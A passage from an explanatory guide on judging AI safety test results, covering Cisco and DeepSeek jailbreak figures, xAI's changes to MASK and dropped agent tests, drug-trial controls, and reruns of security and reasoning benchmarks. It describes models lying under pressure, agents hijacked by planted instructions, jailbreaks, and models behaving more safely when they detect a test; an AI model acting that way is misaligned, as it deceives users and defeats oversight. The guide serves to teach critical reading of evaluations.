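Those are different quantities, so the pair fails the first condition. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless, so the difference can't be called an improvement. DeepSeek's 35.0% is a little closer because it was measured without the filter, but that test still involved no attack.

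Cisco had people verify the jailbreaks but didn't report how often they overruled the automatic check. It also described success as getting an "affirmative answer", and a model can agree to help without providing anything useful, so some of the responses counted in the 100% may be harmless. GPT-4o judged the responses for DeepSeek's HarmBench scores, and the published comparison of its judgments with people's covered DeepSeek's own questions, not HarmBench's.

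The closest comparison is between Cisco's 100% and DeepSeek's 85.9%, since both measure how often attacks succeed against R1 and DeepSeek's figure is certainly for the model alone. The 14-point gap means little because the questions, attacks, judges and probably the number of tries all differ. However, a critic and the developer both found, using different methods, that the model fails most of the time under attack, and this agreement should be taken seriously.

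Neither party tested whether DeepSeek's filter would stop Cisco's attack. Someone could find out by running Cisco's 50 requests and its automated search against R1 with the filter on and off, and having the same people check the answers both times. At Cisco's prices, this would be inexpensive.

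## Check a company's safety report: added instructions, omitted conditions and modified questions

AI companies also run outside researchers' tests on their own models and publish the scores in a model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety testing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a useful case because it used the same three outside tests on several versions of its Grok models and disclosed many of the changes it made to the tests.

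In July 2025, Nolan (2025) criticized xAI for not publishing a safety report, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on August 20, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days later and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. In 2026, it published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August.

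### What the three tests expose

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure lying separately from ignorance. They complained that developers often present a model's factual accuracy as evidence of honesty, when a model can know the truth and still state something else. MASK has 1,500 questions, 1,000 of them public, and works roughly like this:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. In an example from Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a later version of the test's software, the instructions make the model the spokesperson for a man who committed voter fraud. They tell it to protect his reputation "by any means necessary", and someone then asks whether he did it.
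2. The tester asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what the model believes.
3. A second language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicted it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief don't count as lies, so a model can have a low rate without often answering honestly. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest dishonesty rate in Ren and colleagues' full results, at 13.1%, but it gave honest answers only 13.9% of the time.

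*AgentHarm* (2024) tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. The tester asks the agent outright to carry out a harmful task with several steps, such as a fraud or a harassment campaign. The benchmark is also meant to measure how much a jailbreak improves an agent's performance on these tasks, so a full run includes results with and without jailbreaks.

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests whether a third party can hijack an agent. The user asks for something harmless, such as help managing email or booking travel, but the material the agent reads during the task contains a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

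xAI published these results for the three tests. Lower is better in every column, and the AgentHarm figures are all without jailbreaks.

| Model | Lied on MASK | Went along on AgentHarm | Hijacked on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, modified questions | 30% | 33% |
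| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, modified grading | No result | No result |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, modified grading | No result | No result |

The test settings changed over the year, though part of the improvement in the MASK column may be real. Someone who read only that column would think that xAI had practically eliminated lying in that time.

### Instructions aimed at the test

Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. xAI used Grok 4's system prompt to tell the model to be honest, refuse requests showing clear intent to commit serious crimes, and beware of jailbreaks. Grok 4 scored 43% on MASK with the honesty instruction in place.

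xAI disclosed this and wrote that the system prompt "sharply reduces" deception. But it published no score without the prompt, so a reader can't tell how much of the honesty comes from the model and how much from the instruction.

The best available evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who tried the same fix on two older models by adding a sentence asking for honest and truthful answers before the test's own instructions. This raised the honesty score, which is 100% minus the dishonesty rate, by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. If those are percentage points, the first model's dishonesty rate fell from 21.5% to about 9% and the second's from 24.7% to about 16%. Ren and colleagues thought this left substantial room for improvement and argued that models should be honest by default.

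If the instruction helped Grok 4 by the same 9 to 12 points, then without it Grok 4 would have lied on 52% to 55% of the questions. This is only a rough guess, because Grok 4 is a much newer model and probably follows instructions better, so the effect could be larger.

Testing with the honesty instruction in the system prompt is legitimate if customers always get it too, just as users of DeepSeek's own service always get its filter. But many businesses use Grok through xAI's API, which lets them build the model into their own products, and they often write their own system prompts. xAI reported a MASK score for the API version of Grok 4 but not for its consumer app. It didn't say whether the honesty instruction stays in place when a business adds its own system prompt.

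xAI was clearer about Grok Code Fast 1. It put a fixed safety prompt ahead of whatever customers wrote, and it used this prompt in every evaluation and every deployment. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for another model. This is how it should work, since the test then uses the same instructions as the product. However, xAI described the fixed prompt as a reminder of its safety policy, which lists crimes and weapons and has nothing about ordinary lying.

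xAI (2025) wrote in its December safety framework that it uses system prompts to tell its models not to deceive users. But Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a listing for business customers, advises them to add "truthfulness instructions" for high-risk uses. Microsoft doesn't seem to think xAI's own wording is enough for those uses.

Microsoft also ran its own tests of Grok 4 and found it "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered in the same program, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks. Both findings could be correct if Microsoft used harder requests or left out xAI's system prompt.

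xAI's later results show how much a customer's own prompt can matter. In an automated audit, xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. The rate was 16% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 4.20, and xAI blamed the increase on Grok 4.20's being better at following system prompts. It also thought that better instruction-following might explain why Grok 4.20 did better on MASK. If so, the same trait that makes the model more honest under xAI's instructions makes it easier for a customer to misuse under different ones.

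xAI could settle most of this by running MASK twice, with and without the honesty instruction. It already removes its safeguards when it tests whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The score with the instruction would then be the right one for somebody using xAI's app, and the score without it would be a sensible worst case for a business that writes its own prompts.

### A release limit of 50%

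The MASK score was also part of xAI's release policy. xAI (2025) promised quantitative thresholds in a Risk Management Framework issued on the same date as the Grok 4 card. The threshold for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK.

Grok 4 met the limit with 43%. Grok Code Fast 1, whose card came out six days later, exceeded it with 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, acknowledging that it was more dishonest than Grok 4. The company suggested that this was partly because safety training had taught the model to answer anything without clear criminal intent. xAI wasn't seriously concerned, because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

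That reasoning has some basis, since MASK mostly tests statements to the public and few people would use a coding model as a spokesperson. But the limit had no exception for coding models, and a coding model that misreports its own work could do serious damage. xAI didn't mention the limit in the card.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects to the limit itself and argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that tells a customer something false because its instructions reward doing so is doing roughly what it was told. A model that pursues its own goals is more frightening, and it might do well on MASK. The blog's author added that xAI had not replied.

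Even as a test of ordinary honesty, the limit was very loose. In Ren and colleagues' full results, 30 of the 32 models would have met it, and one of the two that failed was xAI's own Grok 2, at 63.0%. Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the number of attempts. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times on 29 of the models and counted a lie if the model lied in any of the ten answers. Under that rule, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and 18 of the 29 models would have failed.

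Grok 4.1 came close to the limit, at 49% with reasoning. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so xAI couldn't be sure the true rate was below 50%.

Still, having a public limit helped, because outsiders could see that xAI had exceeded it. xAI kept the 50% figure in its December 2025 framework. The next version, in effect from June 30 (xAI, 2026), mentions neither the figure nor MASK. Two weeks later, xAI called Grok 4.5's score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

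### Modified questions

xAI tested Grok 4.20 on "a modified version" of MASK and didn't say what it had modified. It printed the result, 27%, next to 43% for Grok 4 and concluded that the new model was "significantly more honest".

The 43% matches the figure in Grok 4's original card, so xAI probably carried it over from the unmodified test. xAI may instead have retested Grok 4 on the new questions and happened to get the same number. It does seem to have updated Grok 4's score on a virology test, which went from 60% in the earlier cards to 55% in this one. The earlier score covered only the test's text questions, and the new one probably covers questions with images too. xAI could have cleared this up with a short note on where the 43% came from.

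The drop of 16 points is too large to be chance, but a change in the questions could produce it. Suppose Grok 4 lied on 430 of 1,000 questions. Removing 219 of those 430 would bring its rate down to 27% without any change to the model:

(430 − 219) ÷ (1,000 − 219) ≈ 27%

Nothing shows that xAI did this, and its modification could equally have made the test harder. Without knowing what changed, a reader can't use the two numbers to measure progress.

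Scores can also differ when nobody is trying to change the test. Inspect Evals got an honesty score of 57.9% for GPT-4.1 on a sample of 300 questions, while the official leaderboard gave 51.13%. Scale Labs' *MASK* describes that leaderboard, which uses 500 questions the company keeps private. The leaderboard would be a better way to compare Grok versions, because xAI can't modify those questions or train on them.

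xAI had handled a similar problem better five months earlier. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its previous cards had reported refusal results for English requests only, although they described a test in six languages. It published the full multilingual results, in which Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests compared with 0% for Grok 4, and warned that they were "not directly comparable" to the old ones. The modified MASK score needed the same warning. Microsoft now tells business customers that Grok 4.2 (another name for Grok 4.20) improves on the honesty of earlier versions. They would have to open xAI's card to learn that it had changed the test.

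### When is a false answer a lie?

For Grok 4.5, xAI changed the grading and renamed the test "MASK-Rectified". The new name is an improvement because it shows readers that this isn't quite MASK. According to a footnote, answers no longer count as lies if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate was 0.67%, about one-fortieth of Grok 4.20's.

xAI's correction has a real argument behind it. In the voter fraud example, the instructions assign the model a part, and a model that plays the part may not be trying to fool anybody. Scale Labs also reports that about half of the prompts in MASK's disinformation category directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't believe, as do 15% to 25% in the other categories. A false answer to such a request might be better described as obedience than as lying.

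Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried to leave out obvious role-play and silly examples, and to use scenarios where the answer could plausibly deceive someone, such as a press statement. They also asked GPT-4o afterward whether what it had said was true, in a question meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o could usually recognize when it had said something false, but not whether it was lying or acting, since an actor would also admit afterward that his lines weren't true.

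Excluding role-play makes sense if the reader wants to know whether Grok deceives people on its own initiative. But the person who asked about the voter fraud gets a false answer even if it is classed as role-play, so the excluded answers are the relevant ones for a reader who wants to know whether Grok will mislead the public when a company deploys it as a spokesperson.

The size of the change also needs explaining. If Grok 4.5 would have scored about 27% under the rules used for Grok 4.20, the new rule excused roughly 97% of its lies. If the rule excused far fewer, Grok 4.5 is much more honest than its predecessor. xAI could show which is true by grading the same answers under both sets of rules, which would take little work because it already has the answers.

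xAI didn't state how many questions MASK-Rectified contains, either. It can't be MASK's 1,000 public questions with one answer to each, because 0.67% of 1,000 is 6.7 answers.

For Grok 4.6, xAI kept the new grading and reported 1.90%, nearly three times Grok 4.5's rate. This is a better comparison than the one between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, since both models were tested under the same test name and stated rule. xAI also deserves credit for publishing the worse result and for noting, in a list of changes five days later, that it had corrected its MASK figure.

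### Omitted conditions and dropped tests

In Grok 4's card, xAI described AgentHarm as a test both with and without jailbreaks, but it reported only the result without them, 14%. An agent that refuses most plain requests may still comply when a jailbreak is used, as many chat models do. xAI did report results with jailbreaks for its own chat test, and later cards stated plainly that the AgentHarm figures were without them.

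*StepGuard* (2026) used AgentDojo to test a safeguard and measured both how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task. xAI reported only the attack success rate for Grok 4, which was 2%, so a reader can't tell whether keeping it that low made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Both scores got much worse with Grok 4.20, which complied with 30% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and succumbed to 33% of AgentDojo's attacks. xAI printed Grok 4's score beside the new one for MASK, where the new model did better, but not for AgentHarm or AgentDojo. Readers had to look up the earlier cards to see the decline. xAI did include some unflattering comparisons elsewhere in the card, such as the rise in cooperation with misuse from 16% to 32%.

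Grok 4.20 isn't necessarily easier to hijack than Grok 4, though. xAI measured Grok 4 with a protective instruction in its system prompt and didn't say whether Grok 4.20 had one. xAI could find out by testing both models with and without the instruction. The instruction alone doesn't guarantee a good score, since attackers hijacked Grok Code Fast 1 in 26.9% of cases even though it had one. xAI described that result as "robustness to prompt injections", the same phrase it had used for Grok 4's 2%.

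xAI also didn't run these three tests on the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, in which several copies of the model work together. It said that MASK's own system prompts interfere with the instructions each copy needs, but it gave no reason for leaving out the other two tests.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 omit both AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and xAI didn't explain why. Companies can have good reasons to replace old tests, such as when every model passes them, but Grok 4.20 had failed about a third of the time on each of these. xAI added other tests, including one of harmful hacking requests and one of long conversations with malicious users, but these mostly cover attacks by the users themselves and don't replace a test of instructions hidden in a document or web page. xAI offers both models as coding agents, which routinely read files that strangers wrote, so AgentDojo has become more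 relevant to its products.

### StrongREJECT as a compliance rate

Grok 4.6's card also includes an outside jailbreak test that the earlier Grok cards did not report. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) designed the test in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because they thought researchers often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work. They found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the model may agree to help and then give a useless answer. Their grader therefore measures how much useful information the answer contains.

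xAI reported something simpler, the share of attacks in which the model gave help that it should have refused. This was 1.5% for Grok 4.5 and 3.9% for Grok 4.6. The two kinds of score can differ even for the same answers. In an invented example, a model helps in 4 of 100 cases, and each of those answers is half as useful as it could be. The compliance rate is 4%, but the average usefulness is 2%. So xAI's 3.9% shouldn't go in a table with other companies' results unless they used the same counting rule and the same jailbreaks.

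The comparison between the two Grok models is more informative. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's own collection of attacks, which is its main jailbreak result, but more than doubled on StrongREJECT. One possible reason is that xAI keeps updating its collection. The 0.73% figure also appears in Grok 4.5's original card, so xAI may not have tested both models on the same attacks. Another possible reason is that xAI uses failures on its own tests to decide what to fix, so a new model should do better on attacks xAI already knows about, even if it is no harder to jailbreak in general.

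## Decide whether the changed test could still have failed

xAI had a sensible reason for changing how it graded MASK, but the new grading could still be too lenient to catch a model that lies. A reader therefore has to check the effect of a change as well as the reason for it. Mayo's severity requirement, which *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) sets out formally, is about the effect: a pass doesn't count if the system would probably have passed anyway.

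This is hard to apply because testers rarely know how often their test would catch a flaw. Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and their solution applies well here.

### What makes "no difference" count in a drug trial

Suppose a company compares its new antidepressant with an established one and finds that patients do equally well on both. Both drugs may work, but the patients may instead have skipped their pills or recovered on their own, in which case a sugar pill would have done just as well.

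The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline known as ICH E10, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial finds a difference between two treatments, that difference shows that the trial could detect one. A finding of no difference doesn't come with this proof, so the company has to supply it in one of two ways:

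- It can point to similar past trials that regularly told effective drugs from ineffective ones, and show that it ran the new trial the same way.
- It can add a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug.

The guideline's advice on side effects is even closer to AI safety testing. A company that wants to show its drug doesn't cause a particular harm should ordinarily include in the trial another drug that does. If the trial doesn't detect the harm from that second drug, a clean result for the new drug isn't evidence that it's free of that harm. In an AI test, a known-failing control likewise shows whether the test can detect the failure.

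The FDA accepts past trials as evidence only if the new trial closely follows their design. By that standard, a company that changes a critic's test can't rely on the original test's record of finding failures and needs to run its own control.

Careless work often makes two treatments look more alike, so a company trying to prove that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to be careful. The FDA notes that a company trying to show no difference has less reason to be careful. The same goes for a developer hoping to find no failures, because weak attacks, few attempts and a lenient judge all improve its score, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

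### How sponsors' drugs kept winning

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two physicians rated the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials without knowing the drugs, the doses or the sponsor. In 27 of the 30, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs often led to opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

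Heres and colleagues then looked for design choices that could explain this:

- Rival companies allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 mg a day, although studies had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg and higher doses caused more side effects. The drug's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials.
- Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded the most effective dose of 20 mg.
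- Doctors have to raise the dose of some drugs slowly. In a short trial, a rival drug that needs no such schedule can reach its full effect sooner.
- Reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded patients whom the older drug had already failed to help. Including them favors the newer drug.
- Some trials would have declared two drugs equivalent even if one had only a little over 60% of the other's effect.
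- Some reports gave favorable results in detail and unfavorable ones in a sentence at the end, or left them out.

Most of these choices are hard to spot without expert knowledge, just as few readers would notice an unsuitable threshold in a face recognition test. Heres and colleagues found that company trials often used better research methods than independent ones, and they didn't accuse the companies of trying to mislead. They also stressed that nobody had proved these choices caused the results. Only a "remake" of a trial without the suspected bias could test that.

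Later evidence suggests that dose mattered in at least one case. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that clozapine at doses above 400 mg a day worked better than risperidone. Heres and colleagues had criticized trials in which the average clozapine dose was below that. But the meta-analysis also found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, so some of the results favoring sponsors' drugs were probably correct.

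### Four questions about the reason for a change

A reader who knows what a company changed in a test can ask four questions:

1. Did the tester give the reason before seeing the result? A reason that appears only afterward could be one of many that the tester looked for. A published plan helps, but *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) argues that it doesn't make severity easier to judge if the tester may depart from it.
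2. Does the change bring the test closer to real use? A higher threshold does if customers use that threshold.
3. Would the tester have made the change if it had lowered the score? Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the tester also made corrections that hurt.
4. Did the tester apply the same settings to competitors? IBM applied its 99% confidence rule only to its own software.

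Bad answers to these questions are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that the change was wrong, since a critic may notice a real mistake only after seeing a strange result. A well-meant change can also make a test too easy, so good answers don't prove that the change was right.

### Run a system that already failed

An experiment is better evidence than any of those answers. The tester takes a system that failed the original test, confirms that its failures were real, and runs it under the new settings. If it fails again, the changed test can still detect that kind of failure. If it passes, then passing the changed test is no evidence that another system lacks the flaw. Even a program with no threshold could have passed Clearview's test, so that test would have done badly in this experiment.

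In an invented example, a critic sends 200 harmful requests to a company's chatbot, which complies with 40% of them. The company releases a new version, changes the test and reports a rate of 4%. That fills in only two of four cells:

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40% | ? |
| New system | ? | 4% |

The old system under the new settings is the known-failing control. The new system under the old settings is an exact repeat of the critic's test. Here are four ways the missing cells could turn out:

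| Old system, new settings | New system, old settings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5% | The new system is much better, and the changes to the test hardly matter |
| 5% | 39% | The changes to the test produced almost all of the gain |
| 15% | 14% | The system and the test both contributed |
| 37% | 36% | The gain appears only when the new system and the new settings come together |

A company with the results in the top row has nothing to hide and should publish all four cells.

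The 5% and 39% row makes the changed test look too lenient, but correcting an old judge that had marked harmless answers as harmful would produce the same pattern. The old system failed 80 requests under the old settings and 10 under the new ones, so someone has to read the 70 answers that no longer count as failures. If most of them were harmless, the company fixed a bad test, but if they were harmful, the changed test can no longer detect them. Either way, the company has not shown that its new system is safer than its old one.

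With 15% and 14%, the new system fails about a third as often as the old one under the old settings, and about a quarter as often under the new ones. The company can claim a three- to fourfold improvement, but not the tenfold one it gets by comparing its two published numbers. IBM's gain was divided between the system and the settings in much the same way.

The 37% and 36% row could occur if the new settings include a safety instruction that the old model ignores and the new one follows. The 4% would then be a fair figure for customers who get the instruction, but customers who don't should expect about 36%.

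If the new settings include several changes, the tester also needs bridge runs, which apply only some of the changes, to separate their effects. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight runs. Adding one change at a time takes only four, but the effect measured for each change can depend on the order in which they are added.

The control should also fail at about the rate in dispute. A test that detects a system failing on 40% of requests may miss one that fails on 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a system has a 13% chance of completing 200 independent requests without a failure.

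### Google's Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024. Some measure whether a language model can find and exploit flaws in a program. The models did poorly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense in their current state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta's test was too hard to show what models could do. Meta had given each model a program's source code and allowed it to reply only with an input meant to trigger the flaw, with no room for reasoning. Google's system, Project Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and try again, for up to 16 steps per attempt.

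A high score on this test is bad news for safety because it means a model can attack software. Google's changes therefore made the test a stricter check on the reassuring claim that models can't. But Google also sells AI models, so a high score could have helped its business.

The post works almost like a series of bridge runs. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 means that it solved every task:

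| Settings | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Google's repeat with Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Same prompt with a better crash detector, one attempt | Not run | 0.32 |
| Same prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42, with the better detector |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

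On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from Naptime's tools and extra steps. Repeating Meta's prompt 20 times raised the score only to 0.20, and all the successes with that prompt were partial, for inputs of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further repetition.

On memory corruption, the better crash detector alone doubled the score. How much Naptime helped depended on the number of attempts. It added only 0.04 with one attempt but 0.34 with 20. The post doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of more room to reason, because Naptime added both at once.

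Google's rerun does well on the four questions. The principles behind the changes appeared with the results, so a reader can't confirm that the principles came first, but they match how human researchers work. Glazunov and Brand gave the same tools to models from OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's did best. They left out Mistral's models because of technical problems.

Glazunov and Brand also fixed a flaw in some of the memory corruption tasks. The model could solve these tasks by entering an unexpected character that crashed the program, an easy solution Meta hadn't intended. When they removed it and ran the tests again, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They published both sets of results, although the post's introduction still cites 0.76.

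A model could still fail the changed test. Even with Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21 on buffer overflows. Unclear instructions may partly explain the low score, though. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

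Google got much the same results when it copied Meta's settings, so Meta's numbers were right for those settings. But Meta was wrong to draw a conclusion about the models' abilities from a test that gave them little chance to show those abilities.

Glazunov and Brand cautioned that the tasks were still far from real security research, partly because every program was sure to contain a flaw. *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark, uses 898 cases from real vulnerabilities and varies the security protections on each to isolate their effect, as a bridge run would. *ExploitGym* reports that the best models exploited a "non-trivial fraction" of the cases. However, the benchmark gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, so it measures the ability to exploit flaws but not to find them.

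### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering and reported that their accuracy fell to near zero once puzzles got complex enough. Critics replied with changed versions of two of the puzzles.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-seat boat for four or more actor-agent pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that this boat can't get six or more pairs across, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

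Removing those puzzles was a correction. The reason came after the results, but it is a mathematical fact whichever side it helps, and Apple dropped the puzzles from a revised version of its paper. But the correction barely weakens Apple's finding, because Apple reports that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran River Crossing with only solvable puzzles and reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled 100 pairs. The boat for 100 pairs had four seats, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. That takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, so the result doesn't completely reverse the original finding.

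Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested four-seat boats but also kept the hard cases. Testing only four-seat boats would have removed most of the chance of failing. Gemini did worst with five pairs and three seats. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, including the three-pair puzzle on which Apple's models did badly. The prompts were nearly the same, so most of that difference probably comes from the model. Running one of Apple's models through the new setup would have shown whether it does.

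The other dispute is about the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Apple asked for the full list of moves. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and the models did very well, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a firm result. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus do most of the writing, and The Decoder reports that he meant the paper as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Its main arguments still deserve an answer.

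Lawsen was right that it is unfair to demand a full list of moves for large stacks. A list for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move, it needs roughly 328,000 tokens, but Apple's limit was 64,000, so no model could have passed. Apple later dropped stacks of more than 12 disks, which is about the size at which a full list reaches the limit.

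But the models began to fail at around eight disks. That takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Apple reports that the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Later work also suggests that length wasn't the main problem:

- Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks.
- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, and none of them ran out.

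Lawsen responded to the length problem by saying that models may stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain why an answer breaks off, but not why it has an illegal move in the middle.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple object to the program format because the solution is so well known that models have probably seen it in training. A model could write the program from memory without being able to follow its steps. They compare accepting a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

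Running the changed test on models known to fail can't settle this, because the models that failed to list the moves passed when asked for a program. Lawsen thinks this shows that they could reason all along, while Apple thinks it shows that the new format no longer tests reasoning. They disagree about what counts as a failure, so each side can accept the other's data. Asking for a program is best seen as an adaptation, which is right for someone who wants the puzzle solved but not for someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure step by step.

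In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step execution separately. They gave newer models the solution strategy, banned tools and split the work into many small requests. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given step wrong at most 8% of the time. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, its errors clustered in a few hard steps, which it got wrong more than half the time.

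Asking o4-mini repeatedly and taking a vote didn't fix those steps, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Having it plan several moves ahead helped much more. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Apple had reported a collapse at four on each side, or 24 moves. The models and the amount of help differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the answers were lists of moves, so Apple's objection to programs doesn't apply. The result counts against Apple's suggestion that models may be hitting "fundamental barriers".

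### When the test stays the same but the model has changed

A company can also get a misleading pass without changing the test. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model can then pass by reproducing memorized answers. Shojaee and colleagues found possible signs of this in scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 set was easier, but models did worse on it. The 2024 problems may have been in their training data.

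The remedy is to write new questions of the same kind, which also changes the test. To check that the new questions aren't harder, the tester can give both the public set and the new set to an older model that could not have trained on either. If the older model does equally well on both and the newer model does much better on the public set, the newer model has probably learned the public questions.

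Models can also detect that they are being tested, even if they have never seen the questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment on this by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. So a model can look safer in a test partly because it has detected the test.

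Other evidence also supports this, though not uniformly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they mention that they may be in a test. It also cites earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the effect of changing a model's awareness varied in size and direction between models.

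Testers can search a model's written reasoning for such remarks, but finding none doesn't mean the model was unaware. Deckenbach and colleagues, also cited there, found that a model may act more safely because of what it learned about evaluations in training, even if nothing it writes shows awareness. The search therefore needs a known-failing control too.

Researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Because they know this model treats tests differently, they can check whether a method for dealing with test recognition works on it. One method that works on it is steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. When the researchers steered the model toward treating the situation as ordinary use, it added type hints less often.

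A company that reruns an old test on a new model could use steering in the same way, or disguise the test as ordinary work, and report results with and without the change. If the model fails more often when it is less likely to suspect a test, the unchanged version was easier to pass.

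## Check what the report discloses

Many of the checks so far depend on facts that only the tester has. Outsiders learned that IBM had left out its less confident answers through the Gender Shades auditors, who looked into why the error rate they had measured was almost five times as high as IBM's. Nobody outside xAI knows how it modified MASK for Grok 4.20. A tester who cites someone else's test could prevent most of these problems by filling in one page and publishing it with the result.

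### A one-page disclosure form

| Entry | What the tester writes down | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settings | The original and new value of each setting: system version, test cases, database, threshold, attack, safeguards, attempts, judge and counting rule | A switch that makes failure rarer or impossible, such as searching only for people who are in the gallery |
| 2. Reasons | Why the tester made each change, and whether this was before or after seeing results | A justification that the tester found afterward |
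| 3. Exclusions | The rule for leaving cases out, and how many it removed from each group | Hard cases missing from the error rate |
| 4. Runs | Every run of the test, published or not, and how the tester chose which to report | The best of several attempts presented as the only one |
| 5. Original settings | The new system's result under the original settings, or why such a run is impossible | A gain that comes from the test and not the system |
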